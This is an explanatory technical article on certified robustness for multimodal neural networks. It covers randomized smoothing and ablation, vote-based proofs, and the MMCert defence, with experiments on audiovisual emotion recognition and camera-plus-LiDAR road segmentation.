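# Certified robustness of multimodal models when a limited part of the input is corrupted

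## What a robustness certificate promises, and how corruption is counted

A multimodal model is a neural network that combines several kinds of data, such as images, sound and text, into one prediction. Research on certified robustness looks for mathematical proofs that a prediction will stay the same when somebody tampers with a limited part of the input. Most of this research concerns models that take only one kind of input. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe *MMCert* as the first certified defence for multimodal models.

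The usual example is a self-driving car, which may carry a camera, a radar and a LiDAR unit that measures distances with laser pulses. A fusion network merges their readings into one picture of the road. Suppose an attacker fixes a printed patch to the vehicle in front. The attacker now controls part of the camera image, while LiDAR and radar work normally. Ordinary training doesn't limit how much a single sensor can affect the result, so the camera can outweigh the two working sensors. Wang and colleagues cite an attack by Cheng and colleagues that undermined a multimodal driving system through its camera alone.

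A stream is one input channel of a multimodal model (most papers call it a "modality"). An element is the smallest unit of a stream that a defence counts, such as a pixel, a LiDAR point, a video frame, an audio sample or a word. The corruption budget is the largest amount of the input that the attacker is assumed to alter.

### Surviving attacks and having a proof

An empirical defence is one that has withstood the attacks researchers have tried. The most successful is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacked inputs during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that such testing shows only that a specific attack found no harmful change. Stronger attacks later broke many of these defences. A certified defence has a proof covering every possible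 change within the budget, including those that no known attack would find.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified methods, explains that attacks give an upper bound on a model's accuracy against the best possible attack, while proofs give a lower bound. For example, if an attack makes a model fail on 30 of 100 test inputs and a proof covers 45 that the model classifies correctly, that accuracy is between 45% and 70%. Better attacks lower the upper bound, and better proofs raise the lower bound.

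Formally, let M = (m_1, …, m_T) be an input with T streams, and let G be the defended model. A certificate for M is a proof that

G(M) = G(M′) for every M′ within the corruption budget of M.

The attacker may know everything about the model, including its parameters, and may use the budget in the most damaging way. Each proof covers a single input and shows that the model's answer cannot change, but not that the answer is right. Wang and colleagues therefore call a prediction "certifiably stable" if no attack within the budget can change it, and "certifiably robust" if it also matches the true label.

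On the road, nobody can tell whether the input that arrives is the clean M or an attacked M′. For many budgets, a certificate computed on that input still guarantees that the clean input would have received the same answer, because the attack can be reversed within the same budget. For example, if an attacker can get from M to M′ by modifying eight pixels, modifying the same eight pixels leads back to M.

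### Four figures from ten inputs

Papers report several easily confused percentages for the same defence. The table shows a hypothetical model's results on ten test inputs, with one fixed corruption budget.

| Inputs | Answer without an attack | Proof that the answer cannot change | Proof of "correct answer or alarm" under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | correct | yes | yes |
| 5–6 | correct | no | yes |
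| 7 | correct | no | no |
| 8 | wrong | yes | no |
| 9 | wrong | no | no |
| 10 | none (abstains) | no | no |

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the defended model gets right, here 70%. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs whose answers are both correct and proven stable. Only inputs 1 to 4 qualify, so it is 40%. Input 8 has a valid certificate but doesn't count because its answer is wrong. Certified accuracy is defined for a specific budget and cannot rise as the budget grows.

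A model abstains when it declines to answer, in most schemes because the evidence for the leading answer is too weak. The abstention rate in the table is 10%. Abstaining on a clean input lowers clean accuracy just as a mistake does.

The last column shows certified detection, a weaker guarantee under which the attacked system either answers correctly or raises an alarm. It holds for inputs 1 to 6, or 60%. This guarantee is attractive because detecting corruption takes fewer healthy sensors than correcting it. However, a system that raised an alarm on every input would satisfy it, so a detection figure means little without the rate of false alarms on clean inputs. A car also needs a safe way to respond after an alarm.

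### Elements, whole streams and distances

The first way to state a budget is to count elements. The attacker may alter up to r_1 elements in the first stream, r_2 in the second and so on, changing each to any value. Wang and colleagues distinguish modifying elements from adding and deleting them. A camera image has a fixed number of pixels, so only modification applies, but an attacker can also lengthen or shorten an audio track. Element counts suit attacks that are severe but local, such as a patch on a road sign or a handful of false LiDAR points.

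A budget of s whole streams allows the attacker to replace everything in any s of them, as someone who has taken over a camera's data link could do. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), a set of test questions that provides no certificates, counts corruption this way. Each input has a visual, an audio and a text stream, and the benchmark replaces one or more of them with material about a different subject. With two streams replaced, the remaining clean stream was usually enough to answer the question, and abstaining was the right response in at most 4% of cases. With all three replaced, abstaining was right in about 98% of cases. The first result does not carry over to a deliberate attacker, who can make two corrupted streams support the same wrong answer. The benchmark draws each replacement independently, so two false streams will rarely agree.

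The third kind of budget is a distance. Every element may change, as long as the total change is small. The most common measure is the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the scale with images whose brightness values, from 0 to 255, are divided by 255. An l2 distance of 1.0 then allows a change, on the original scale, of 255 in one pixel, 25 in each of 100 pixels, or 8 in each of 1,000.

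A proof for one of these budgets does not necessarily cover another. For example, the input could be a greyscale camera image of 224 by 224 pixels, scaled in the same way.

- Turning eight black pixels white fits an element budget of eight. The l2 distance is √8, or about 2.8, so a certificate for distance 1.0 does not apply.
- Brightening all 50,176 pixels by one step out of 255 is invisible to the eye. The distance is 224/255, or about 0.88, which the distance certificate covers, but the change exceeds the element budget more than six thousand times over.
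- A certificate for one whole stream covers both of these attacks, since they touch only the camera. It fails to cover an attacker who alters a single pixel and a single LiDAR point, because that attacker has touched two streams.

Certified accuracies for different kinds of budget therefore cannot be compared directly. If one defence certifies 40% of inputs against eight altered pixels and another certifies 40% at distance 1.0, these figures do not show which defence is better.

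A mixed budget is needed when an attacker can corrupt more than one kind of input. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who changes up to d tokens (words or word pieces) of a text and also moves the accompanying image by a bounded l2 distance. They show that it is invalid in general to combine a certificate for the text with the image held fixed and a certificate for the image with the text held fixed, because an attack can stay within both separate limits and still change the joint decision.

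### Proof by voting

Nearly all certificates for large models are based on a vote. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of an input and runs an ordinary network, the base model, on each. The most frequent answer becomes the output of the defended model, also called the voted model. The alteration may be ablation, which hides all but a random selection of elements, or random noise. Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every pixel, a technique called randomized smoothing.

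The vote helps because the attacker controls the input but not the random alteration. If the budget is small, the copies made from the attacked input closely resemble those made from the clean one. With ablation, many of the random subsets miss the corrupted elements. With noise, the random changes mask the attacker's. In both cases the attack can change only a limited share of the votes, so an answer that led by a wide enough margin must still win. The base model has to handle altered copies, so developers usually train it on inputs altered in the same way.

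To turn this into a proof, the defender needs the true vote share p_A, the probability that the base model gives the leading answer A on a random copy. Computing it exactly would mean running the network on every possible copy. The defender instead draws N copies at random, counts the N_A votes for A, and calculates a cautious lower bound on p_A. This is Monte Carlo estimation, and the standard bound is that of Clopper and Pearson:

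p_low = Beta(α; N_A, N − N_A + 1)

The right-hand side is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with the two parameters shown. p_low is the vote share at which a count of N_A or more would occur with probability α. At any lower share, such a count would be even less likely. The bound exceeds the true share with probability at most α, which papers commonly set to 0.001.

When all N votes agree, the formula reduces to α^(1/N). With α = 0.001, the lower bound on the share is 93.3% for 100 unanimous votes, 99.3% for 1,000, and 99.993% for 100,000, and it stays below 100% for any finite number of votes.

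The certificate holds with confidence 1 − α, here 99.9%. The remaining risk is that the defender happens to draw an unrepresentative set of copies, and a cleverer attacker cannot increase it. This risk applies to each input separately, so among thousands of certified inputs, a few certificates may be false.

Tight bounds are slow to compute. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 votes to certify each photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection, which took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate used 100 votes and took 0.15 seconds. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) also gives about 100,000 runs of the network as the usual number, and describes procedures that need fewer runs to decide whether an input is robust at a given distance, with the same statistical guarantee.

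The model also abstains more often when it uses fewer votes. In the ImageNet tests, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Near the edge of the certified budget, an attacker can make the model abstain often by pushing the vote close to a tie, even though infinitely many votes would still give the correct answer.

### The worst base model that fits the vote

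The remaining step is to bound the vote after an attack, given the vote before it. The defender knows how the random copies are distributed but treats the base model as a black box. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on statistical tests, gives the bound by identifying the worst case. This is the base model that gives A the smallest share on copies of the attacked input, among all those that would give A a share of p_A on copies of the clean input. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains that this least robust model outputs A on copies that are likely to arise from the clean input and unlikely to arise from the attacked one.

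For example, suppose there are two possible answers and the copies come in three kinds. The clean input produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the attacked input with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If answer A has 0.8 of the vote on the clean input, the worst-case model answers A on the first two kinds and never on the third. Under attack, A gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 of the vote and still wins. If A has only 0.6 of the clean vote, the worst-case model answers A on the first kind and on a third of the second. Under attack, A then gets 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and loses, so there is no certificate. A full certificate requires the same calculation for the most damaging attack within the budget, with the Clopper–Pearson bound in place of the unknown true share.

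For Gaussian noise the worst base model turns out to be very simple: it divides the input space by a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the attack. From this Cohen and colleagues derive the distance within which the vote cannot change. In the two-answer case it is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_low)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a hundred unanimous votes certify a distance of about 0.75 and a hundred thousand certify about 1.9. The network and the image are the same in both cases, and only the amount of evidence differs.

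The formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the base model, because for any attack beyond R, some model would produce the observed vote and still fail under that attack. A real network is unlikely to be that model, so the absence of a certificate is not evidence that a successful attack exists.

Stronger noise allows larger certified distances but makes the noisy copies harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the noise level that did best at distance 0.5 gave a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49%. The level that did best at distance 3.0 gave a clean accuracy of 44% and a certified accuracy of 12%.

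### Why not verify the network itself?

An older method, which needs no voting, follows the set of all permitted inputs through the network and computes the range of values that an attack could produce at each layer. The result is usually free of statistical risk, but exact verification is NP-complete, and the faster approximate methods often give bounds too loose to be useful, as Li and colleagues explain. Progress on small networks has been considerable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. However, the vision transformers and object detector in the benchmarks had to be greatly reduced first. The transformers had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the detector was a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller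 core that read images of 52 by 52 pixels. Size is not the only difficulty, because one image classifier in the competition had 138 million parameters. But even on six convolutional networks trained to be verifiable, the winning tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. A fusion network for driving combines several large encoders with attention layers and full-resolution sensor data, so most work on such models treats the network as a black box and certifies the vote.

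## Randomized ablation: voting over random subsets of the input

The earliest element-counting scheme relevant to multimodal models was designed for single images. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019; presented at the AAAI conference in 2020) considers an attacker who may change up to r pixels anywhere in the image, each to any value. The method votes over copies of the image, each of which keeps k of the n pixels, chosen at random, and hides the rest. On MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, Levine and Feizi's preferred setting keeps only 45 pixels per copy. If an attacker alters eight pixels, most copies contain none of them.

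### How far r altered elements can move the vote

There are C(n, k) ways to choose k elements out of n, all equally likely. If the attacker has altered r elements, C(n−r, k) of these subsets avoid every one of them. The probability that a random subset contains no corrupted element is therefore

overlap = C(n−r, k) / C(n, k).

A subset that avoids the altered elements produces exactly the same copy from the clean input as from the attacked one, so the base model gives the same answer to both. Only the other subsets, a share of 1 − overlap, can change their vote. In the worst case all of them voted for the leading class A before the attack and vote for the runner-up B afterwards. A's share then falls by 1 − overlap and B's rises by the same amount. A is certain to stay ahead if

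p_A − p_B > 2 × (1 − overlap).

Altering fewer than r elements only raises the overlap, so the proof covers smaller attacks too.

For example, an input with ten elements has 45 possible pairs when k = 2. Suppose the base model answers A on 33 of them and B on 12. Each element belongs to nine pairs, so an attacker who alters one element can change at most nine votes, which leaves A ahead by 24 to 21. In the formula, the overlap is 36/45 = 0.8 and the required lead is 0.4, while A's actual lead is 21/45, or about 0.47. Altering two elements affects 17 pairs. If all 17 switch from A to B, A loses by 16 to 29, so there is no certificate for r = 2.

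For real images, Levine and Feizi estimate the vote from a random sample, with p_low as the lower bound on A's share. Their experiments apply a simpler test, p_low − (1 − overlap) > 0.5, which guarantees that A keeps a majority. This test avoids bounding the share of every other class, but it misses some certificates when the remaining votes are split among many classes.

The values of n and k limit the certified budget, however accurate the base model is. A's lead cannot exceed 1, so certification requires an overlap above one half. For small k/n the overlap is roughly (1 − k/n)^r, so the largest provable budget is a little under 0.69 n/k. With 45 of 784 pixels kept, the limit is 11 pixels.

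The derivation does not require the elements to be pixels. *SMSR* (2026), for instance, applies the same argument to the entries that an AI agent retrieves from its memory, some of which an attacker may have planted.

### Hiding an element, and learning to do without it

Levine and Feizi encode hidden pixels so that the network can distinguish them from real black pixels. Each greyscale pixel gets two numbers, its brightness s and the inverse 1 − s. White becomes (1, 0), black (0, 1) and mid-grey (0.5, 0.5), while a hidden pixel is (0, 0), which no real brightness can produce. Colour images get six channels instead of three. On MNIST, this encoding helped only slightly. Filling hidden pixels with the training set's average brightness instead lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 96.3% and the median certified budget from eight pixels to seven. Average grey is rare enough in the digits that the network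 can still tell which pixels are missing.

Text has no brightness values to invert, so *RS-Del* (2023), which studies sequence classifiers, adds a special "missing" symbol to the vocabulary. It also keeps a fixed proportion of the elements rather than a fixed number, because sequences vary in length.

Replacing the unselected pixels with random values works much less well than hiding them. Lee and colleagues published a replacement scheme in the same year, with median certified budgets of four pixels on MNIST and a single colour channel of one pixel on ImageNet. By hiding pixels instead, Levine and Feizi reached medians of eight pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet. With random replacements, the input doesn't show the model which values are original. Levine and Feizi calculated that when both methods keep about a tenth of an ImageNet-sized input, hiding the rest preserves more than twice as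 much information about the original as replacing it does, assuming, unrealistically, that all images are equally likely.

Ordinary networks are not trained on images with 94% of their pixels missing, so developers train the base model on ablated inputs, with the same k as at test time. Levine and Feizi found unexpected overfitting when they did this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. With 75 pixels kept, the base model classified 99.3% of ablated training images correctly but only 74.1% of ablated test images, so it had memorised training images even though it was given only ablated versions of them. A larger network raised the test figure by only about one percentage point. Voting recovered part of the loss, and the voted model classified 78.3% of the test images correctly.

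### The original results

Increasing k, the number of visible pixels, makes each copy easier to recognise, which raises clean accuracy and the lead of the winning class, but it also makes each copy more likely to include an altered pixel. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The median certified budget is the largest number of altered pixels for which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

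| Test images | Pixels kept, k | Clean accuracy | Median certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 784 pixels | 5 | 32.3% | none |
| | 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| | 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| | 100 | 98.8% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,024 pixels | 25 | 68.4% | 6 |
| | 75 | 78.3% | 7 |
| | 150 | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet, 50,176 pixels | 500 | 52.8% | 0 |
| | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 |
| | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 |

Ordinary networks reach about 99% clean accuracy on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on ImageNet. At its most robust setting, the defence therefore lowers clean accuracy by about two points on MNIST and about 15 on each of the other two. The certificates hold with 95% confidence, lower than the 99.9% common elsewhere, but repeating the MNIST and ImageNet runs with 100,000 votes at 99.9% confidence left the medians unchanged.

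The certified number of pixels varies widely across ImageNet images, and images that the model gets wrong lower the median to 16. Among the 61% of images certified for the correct class with k = 1,000, the median was 33 pixels, just below the limit of 34 for that k. For at least half of these images, then, the model gave the same answer on more than 98% of the copies, and only a smaller k could have extended the proof. Even 33 pixels is a very small part of a photograph, less than a six-by-six patch.

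Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST model with the Pointwise attack, which needs only the model's answers. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with nine for an undefended network and 22 for the best earlier defence in the comparison. Every query took 10,000 runs of the base model, so the test covered only 275 images. The number of pixels an attacker must change to fool the model on a typical digit lies between the proven eight and the 31 that this attack needed, and a better attack might well need fewer than 31. Sparse attacks have since improved. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports one that leaves a ResNet-18, an image classifier without a voting defence, with 10.5% accuracy after changes to 20 pixels.

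### A bound that cannot be improved, and ways around it

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) show in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* that a better proof could get almost nothing more out of the same votes. (The L0 norm is the number of altered elements.) They sort the ablated copies into those that only the clean input can produce, those that only the attacked input can produce, and those that both can produce. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst base model answers A on every copy of the first kind and B on every copy of the second, which is the complete switch of votes assumed above.

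Their improvement uses the fact that a vote share must be a whole number of subsets divided by C(n, k). They can therefore round a lower bound on p_A up to the next possible share, and an upper bound on p_B down. With the 45 pairs of the small example, a lower bound of 0.70 becomes 32/45, or 0.711. With 45 of 784 pixels there are more than 10^70 subsets, so rounding makes no noticeable difference. Jia and colleagues likewise found negligible differences from the original bound on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their more important result is a proof that the bound is tight, as the one for Gaussian noise is. A larger certificate therefore requires better estimates of the vote, a better base model or some knowledge of how that model works.

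Jia and colleagues tightened the estimates by bounding the vote shares of all classes jointly, which slightly raised certified accuracy against five altered pixels, from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet and from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10. They also tested Gaussian smoothing, which certifies against changes within a given l2 distance. Altering five colour pixels can move an image by an l2 distance of √15, about 3.9, and Gaussian smoothing certified no images at that distance. If the true label only has to be among the model's top three predictions, ablation certifies 69.2% of ImageNet images against five altered pixels.

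Methods that do not use random subsets have certified larger budgets on small images. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) describes a classifier that stores labelled boxes, each giving a permitted brightness range for every pixel. It gives an image the label of the box that the fewest of its pixels fall outside. Altering one pixel changes each box's count of outside pixels by at most one, so the label cannot change if the attacker alters fewer pixels than half the difference between the lowest count and the lowest count for a box with another label. The median budget on MNIST is 13 pixels, against ten for ablation with Jia and colleagues' analysis, and the certificate carries no statistical risk. Such boxes are hard to learn for images much more complicated than digits and simple pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10,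 the highest median among these comparisons is also 13, against ten for ablation. It comes from *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023), which uses fixed pixel partitions.

Work from 2025 extends element-count certificates to other settings rather than achieving higher medians on these images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, speed up an exact verifier, which decides whether any change to t pixels can fool an ordinary network. Checking every set of t pixels is infeasible beyond t = 2, so the verifier covers these sets with larger ones of up to 200 pixels and splits a larger set only when the proof fails. The new method bounds each neuron by adding up only the t largest single-pixel effects, instead of the effects of all pixels in the set. On the hardest benchmarks,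 this made the verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with an average of about three. Exact verification needs no vote and does not reduce clean accuracy, but the networks were small image classifiers, and a single image could occupy eight GPUs for up to five hours. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still judges that randomized smoothing scales better.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies GPT-4o, used as a detector on a collection of harmful requests, against changes to 2.02 tokens on average. In its random copies of the input, tokens are replaced rather than hidden. A few well-chosen edits can change what a request means, and the certificates come fairly close to the paper's estimate of how many edits that takes.

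### Merging several streams into one list

Ablation extends directly to multimodal input. The defender puts the elements of all streams into one list, draws k of them at random, and returns them to their original streams before running the base model. If the attacker may alter r_1 elements in one stream and r_2 in another, the same proof holds with n as the total length of the list and r = r_1 + r_2.

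Wang and colleagues tried this on video clips in which an actor expresses an emotion. Each clip has 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames, so the list has 79,488 entries. They kept 3,000 entries (3.8%) in each copy, so an average copy contains about four image frames and nearly 3,000 audio frames. The mix varies from copy to copy, and about one copy in 64 contains no image frames. This variation makes the base model harder to train and its votes less consistent.

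Changing k cannot fix this, because the same sampling rate applies to both streams. Keeping 1,000 entries would make each copy less likely to include altered audio frames, but copies would have an average of 1.4 image frames, and a quarter would have none. Keeping more entries would retain more image frames but also add thousands of audio frames that the model may not need, and each one would raise the chance of including corrupted input.

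The merged budget is also crude, because each altered frame lowers the overlap equally, even though eight image frames are 7% of the images in a clip and eight audio frames are 0.01% of the audio. A proof for eight changes to each must also hold for an attacker who makes all 16 changes to the images, even if the defender isn't concerned about that attack.

For those 16 changes the overlap is 0.54, so under the original majority test the leading emotion needs more than 96% of the vote. Wang and colleagues drew 100 copies per clip, and even 100 unanimous votes prove only that the leading emotion's share is at least 93.3%. The merged scheme certified none of the clips, while sampling each stream separately certified more than 40% with the same number of votes. The merged scheme failed partly because the sample was small, since 1,000 unanimous votes would have passed the test. Even with a larger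 sample, the defender would still have only a single rate for 108 pictures and 79,380 short pieces of audio.

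## MMCert: sampling each stream separately

MMCert, which Wang and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2024, samples each stream separately instead of sampling from a merged list. The defender randomly draws k_i of the n_i elements in stream i and hides the rest. Each copy combines the samples from all the streams, and the defender takes a vote over the base model's predictions on N copies, as before. In the emotion clips, every copy contains five of the 108 image frames and 1,000 of the 79,380 audio frames, so every copy has some images.

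### Multiplying the overlaps

The defender draws from each stream independently, so the probability that a copy contains no corrupted element is the product of the single-stream overlaps:

overlap = [C(n_1−r_1, k_1) / C(n_1, k_1)] × … × [C(n_T−r_T, k_T) / C(n_T, k_T)].

For example, suppose the defender draws two elements from the earlier input of ten and two from a second stream of 20. If the attacker alters one element in each stream, the overlaps are 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.72, so 28% of the copies contain a corrupted element.

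As with a single stream, the leading answer A is safe from the runner-up B if

p_A − p_B ≥ 2 × (1 − overlap).

In the example, A needs a lead of 0.56. When each k_i is small compared with n_i, a rule of thumb can replace the product. Each altered element in stream i adds about k_i/n_i to a total across all streams, which must stay below 0.69 to keep the overlap above one half.

The defender estimates the lead from the N sampled votes, using a lower Clopper–Pearson bound for A and an upper one for B. To make all the bounds hold at once, the defender divides the permitted error α by the number of possible answers C. With seven emotions and α = 0.001, a hundred unanimous votes give a lower bound of 91.5% on A's share, compared with 93.3% if α is not divided.

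### Elements that are modified, added or deleted

Theorem 1 of MMCert is more general, because it also covers attacks that change the length of a stream. It is easiest to read as a count of copies. Let S be the number of different copies that the clean input can produce, S′ the number that the attacked input can produce, and E the number that both can produce. The theorem certifies the answer A if

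S·p_A − (S − E) ≥ S·p_B + (S′ − E).

The left side is A's original vote count minus the number of copies that the attack has made impossible. The right side is B's original vote count plus the number of copies that the attack has made newly possible. (The published version divides both sides by S′ and rounds the bounds to whole numbers of copies, which has no practical effect when S is this large.) The three kinds of attack differ only in which copies they make impossible and which they make newly possible.

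- Modifying elements removes some copies and creates the same number of new ones. S′ equals S, and the condition becomes the one above, with a required lead of 2 × (1 − E/S).
- Deleting elements removes copies without creating any. S′ equals E, and the required lead is 1 − E/S, half as much for the same number of elements.
- Adding elements creates new copies and removes none. S equals E, and the required lead is S′/S − 1.

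The table gives the required leads for the emotion clips when the attacker changes the same number of frames in both streams.

| Frames changed in each stream | Overlap (modification) | Lead needed: modification | Lead needed: addition | Lead needed: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.610 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 0.572 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 11 | 0.503 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
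| 12 | 0.471 | impossible | 0.99 | 0.53 |

For addition and deletion, the proof counts a copy as common to both inputs if it consists of the same elements, and assumes that the base model then gives the same answer. If an attacker deletes one audio frame near the beginning, all later frames move one place earlier. A base model that receives the surviving frames at their positions in the clip, with blanks between them, would then receive a different input. The certificate is valid if the base model receives the selected frames in order but without their positions, or if each frame carries a time stamp that the attacker cannot change. Modification leaves every other element in its place, so it does not cause this problem.

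### Recognising emotions from faces and voices

The first experiment uses RAVDESS, which contains 60 short recordings of speech from each of 24 actors. The model classifies each clip as one of seven emotions: calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised or disgusted. Wang and colleagues cut or padded the clips to 3.6 seconds. They trained on 16 actors, validated on four and tested on the remaining four, so the test set has about 240 clips from only four actors.

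The base model comes from Chumachenko, Iosifidis and Gabbouj (2022), in *Self-attention fusion for audiovisual emotion recognition with incomplete data*. One branch extracts features from each image frame with a network designed to recognise facial expressions, then combines them over time. A second branch processes the sound. The branches exchange attention scores, which give the most weight in the final answer to moments when the two streams agree. Chumachenko and colleagues randomly blanked or distorted one stream during training. They found that this greatly improved results when a stream was missing or noisy, and also helped when both were intact. This training gives no guarantee against an attacker, and it does not prepare the network for a clip with 95% of its frames missing. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the base model on clips from which they kept a random 0% to 5% of each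 stream.

The experiments used N = 100 sampled copies per clip and α = 0.001. MMCert's certified accuracy is above 40% when the attacker can modify eight frames in each stream, but falls to zero when the attacker can modify ten. It is above 40% when the attacker can add ten frames to each stream, and above 60% when the attacker can delete ten from each.

These results agree well with the table. Ten added frames require a lead of 0.78, almost exactly the same as eight modified ones, and certified accuracy is above 40% in both cases. Ten deleted frames require a lead of only 0.46, which more clips reach.

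The loss in clean accuracy is harder to establish. Wang and colleagues plot certified accuracy for a budget of zero but do not state its value, and they do not report how the undefended network performs on the same four actors. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the deletion result shows that the voted model classifies more than 60% of the unattacked clips correctly, compared with about 14% for guessing. The plotted value at zero budget is also not quite the clean accuracy of the vote, because even there the lead has to be statistically secure. With 100 votes split between two emotions, the winner needs at least 69.

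The certified budgets for images and audio cover very different lengths of time. Eight image frames last about a quarter of a second. The audio has 79,380 frames in 3.6 seconds, or 22,050 per second, which is a standard sampling rate for digital sound, so each audio frame is evidently a single sample of the waveform. Eight of these last about a third of a millisecond. Even if no image frames are changed, the overlap falls below one half at 55 audio frames, or 2.5 milliseconds of sound, and an audible click can easily last longer than that.

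Each set of votes certifies a range of combined budgets because the votes do not depend on r_1 and r_2. For a clip with 100 unanimous votes, the proof covers changes to 8 image frames and 11 audio frames, 10 image frames and 3 audio frames, or 42 audio frames alone. An altered image frame uses up nearly four times as much of the permitted loss as an altered audio frame, because each copy includes 4.6% of the images and 1.3% of the audio.

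### How the number of votes sets the cut-off

The drop from over 40% at eight frames to zero at ten comes from the change in the required lead, not from a failure of the base model. The certificates for every budget are computed from the same votes on the clean clip.

A hundred unanimous votes for A prove that A has at least 91.5% and B at most 8.5%, a lead of 0.83. Eight modified frames require a lead of 0.78, which takes at least 99 of the 100 votes to prove. More than 40% of the clips must therefore have had almost unanimous votes. Nine modified frames require a lead of 0.855, which even 100 unanimous votes cannot prove.

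These figures use the standard Clopper–Pearson upper bound for B, Beta(1 − α/C; N_B + 1, N − N_B). The formula printed in the MMCert paper uses N_B and N − N_B + 1 as the last two parameters, so the bound is undefined when B has no votes. If software treated the bound as zero in that case, a unanimous clip would have a lead of 0.915, enough to pass at nine frames but not at ten. The reported zero at ten frames is consistent with both versions, but only the standard one gives a valid proof.

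With more votes, the same base model can certify more.

| Votes per clip, all for A | Lead they prove | Most frames certified in each stream |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 11 |
| unlimited | 1 | 11 |

Wang and colleagues tested 20, 100 and 1,000 votes and likewise found that certified accuracy rises with N. A less strict α also helps, because accepting a higher risk of a false certificate tightens the bounds. The time needed grows in proportion to N. Certifying 10 frames instead of 8 takes ten times as many runs of the network, and certifying 11 takes up to ten times as many as certifying 10, but no number of votes can certify 12.

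The small sample is also part of why the merged list failed at eight changes per stream. With unlimited votes, the merged list could certify up to 18 changes in total, or nine per stream if split evenly, compared with 11 per stream for MMCert. Separate sampling is better, but 40% against 0% exaggerates the advantage, because the number of votes used was enough for MMCert at that budget and too few for the merged list.

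### Labelling every pixel of a road

In the second experiment, road segmentation, the model decides whether each pixel of a camera image shows drivable road. The inputs are a colour image of 375 by 1,242 pixels and a LiDAR-derived depth image of the same size. MMCert treats the task as 465,750 separate classifications, one per pixel. Each run of the base model labels all the pixels at once, so the same 100 copies provide the votes for every pixel.

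If each pixel's certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false, an image with this many pixels could contain hundreds of false certificates. The simplest remedy is to divide α by the number of pixels and apply this very strict limit to each one. MMCert instead uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which Fischer and colleagues had already applied to the segmentation of single images. For every pixel, the defender calculates the smallest error probability at which the certificate would still hold. The defender sorts these values, smallest first, and compares the first with α/465,750, the second with α/465,749, and so on, until a value exceeds its limit. All pixels before that point receive a certificate, and the model abstains on the others.

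The limits relax as more pixels pass. Once 90% have passed, the limit for the next pixel is about ten times less strict than it was for the first. The chance that an image contains any false certificate is still at most α.

Wang and colleagues summarise the certified pixels with three measures, all of which count a pixel without a certificate as an error, even if its label is correct. Certified pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that are correct and certified. Certified IoU (intersection over union) divides the number of correct, certified road pixels by that number plus all errors. The certified F-score is similar but counts the correct, certified road pixels twice. If an image has ten pixels, with five certified correctly as road, three certified correctly as background and two without a certificate, the accuracy is 80%, the IoU is 71% and the F-score is 83%. An attack within the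 budget cannot push the real values below these figures.

The measures need adjusting when the model labels LiDAR points instead of pixels, because the attacker can then add or delete some of the points to be labelled. MMCert assumes the worst case, counting every added point as an error and every deleted point as one that had been certified.

The proof is also conservative because it applies the same overlap to every pixel. A false depth reading in the lower left corner weakens the guarantee for a pixel in the upper right as much as for the pixels next to the reading. A real network's label for the distant pixel may hardly depend on that reading, but the proof cannot use this because it treats the network as a black box.

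The KITTI Road data set has 289 images with published labels. Wang and colleagues trained on 231 and tested on 58. They kept k_1 = 9,000 colour pixels (1.9%) and k_2 = 1,000 depth pixels (0.2%) in each copy, and compared this with drawing 10,000 pixels from a merged list of both. MMCert had higher certified pixel accuracy, F-score and IoU at every budget they tried, whether the attacker could alter equal numbers of colour and depth pixels or up to four times as many in one image as in the other.

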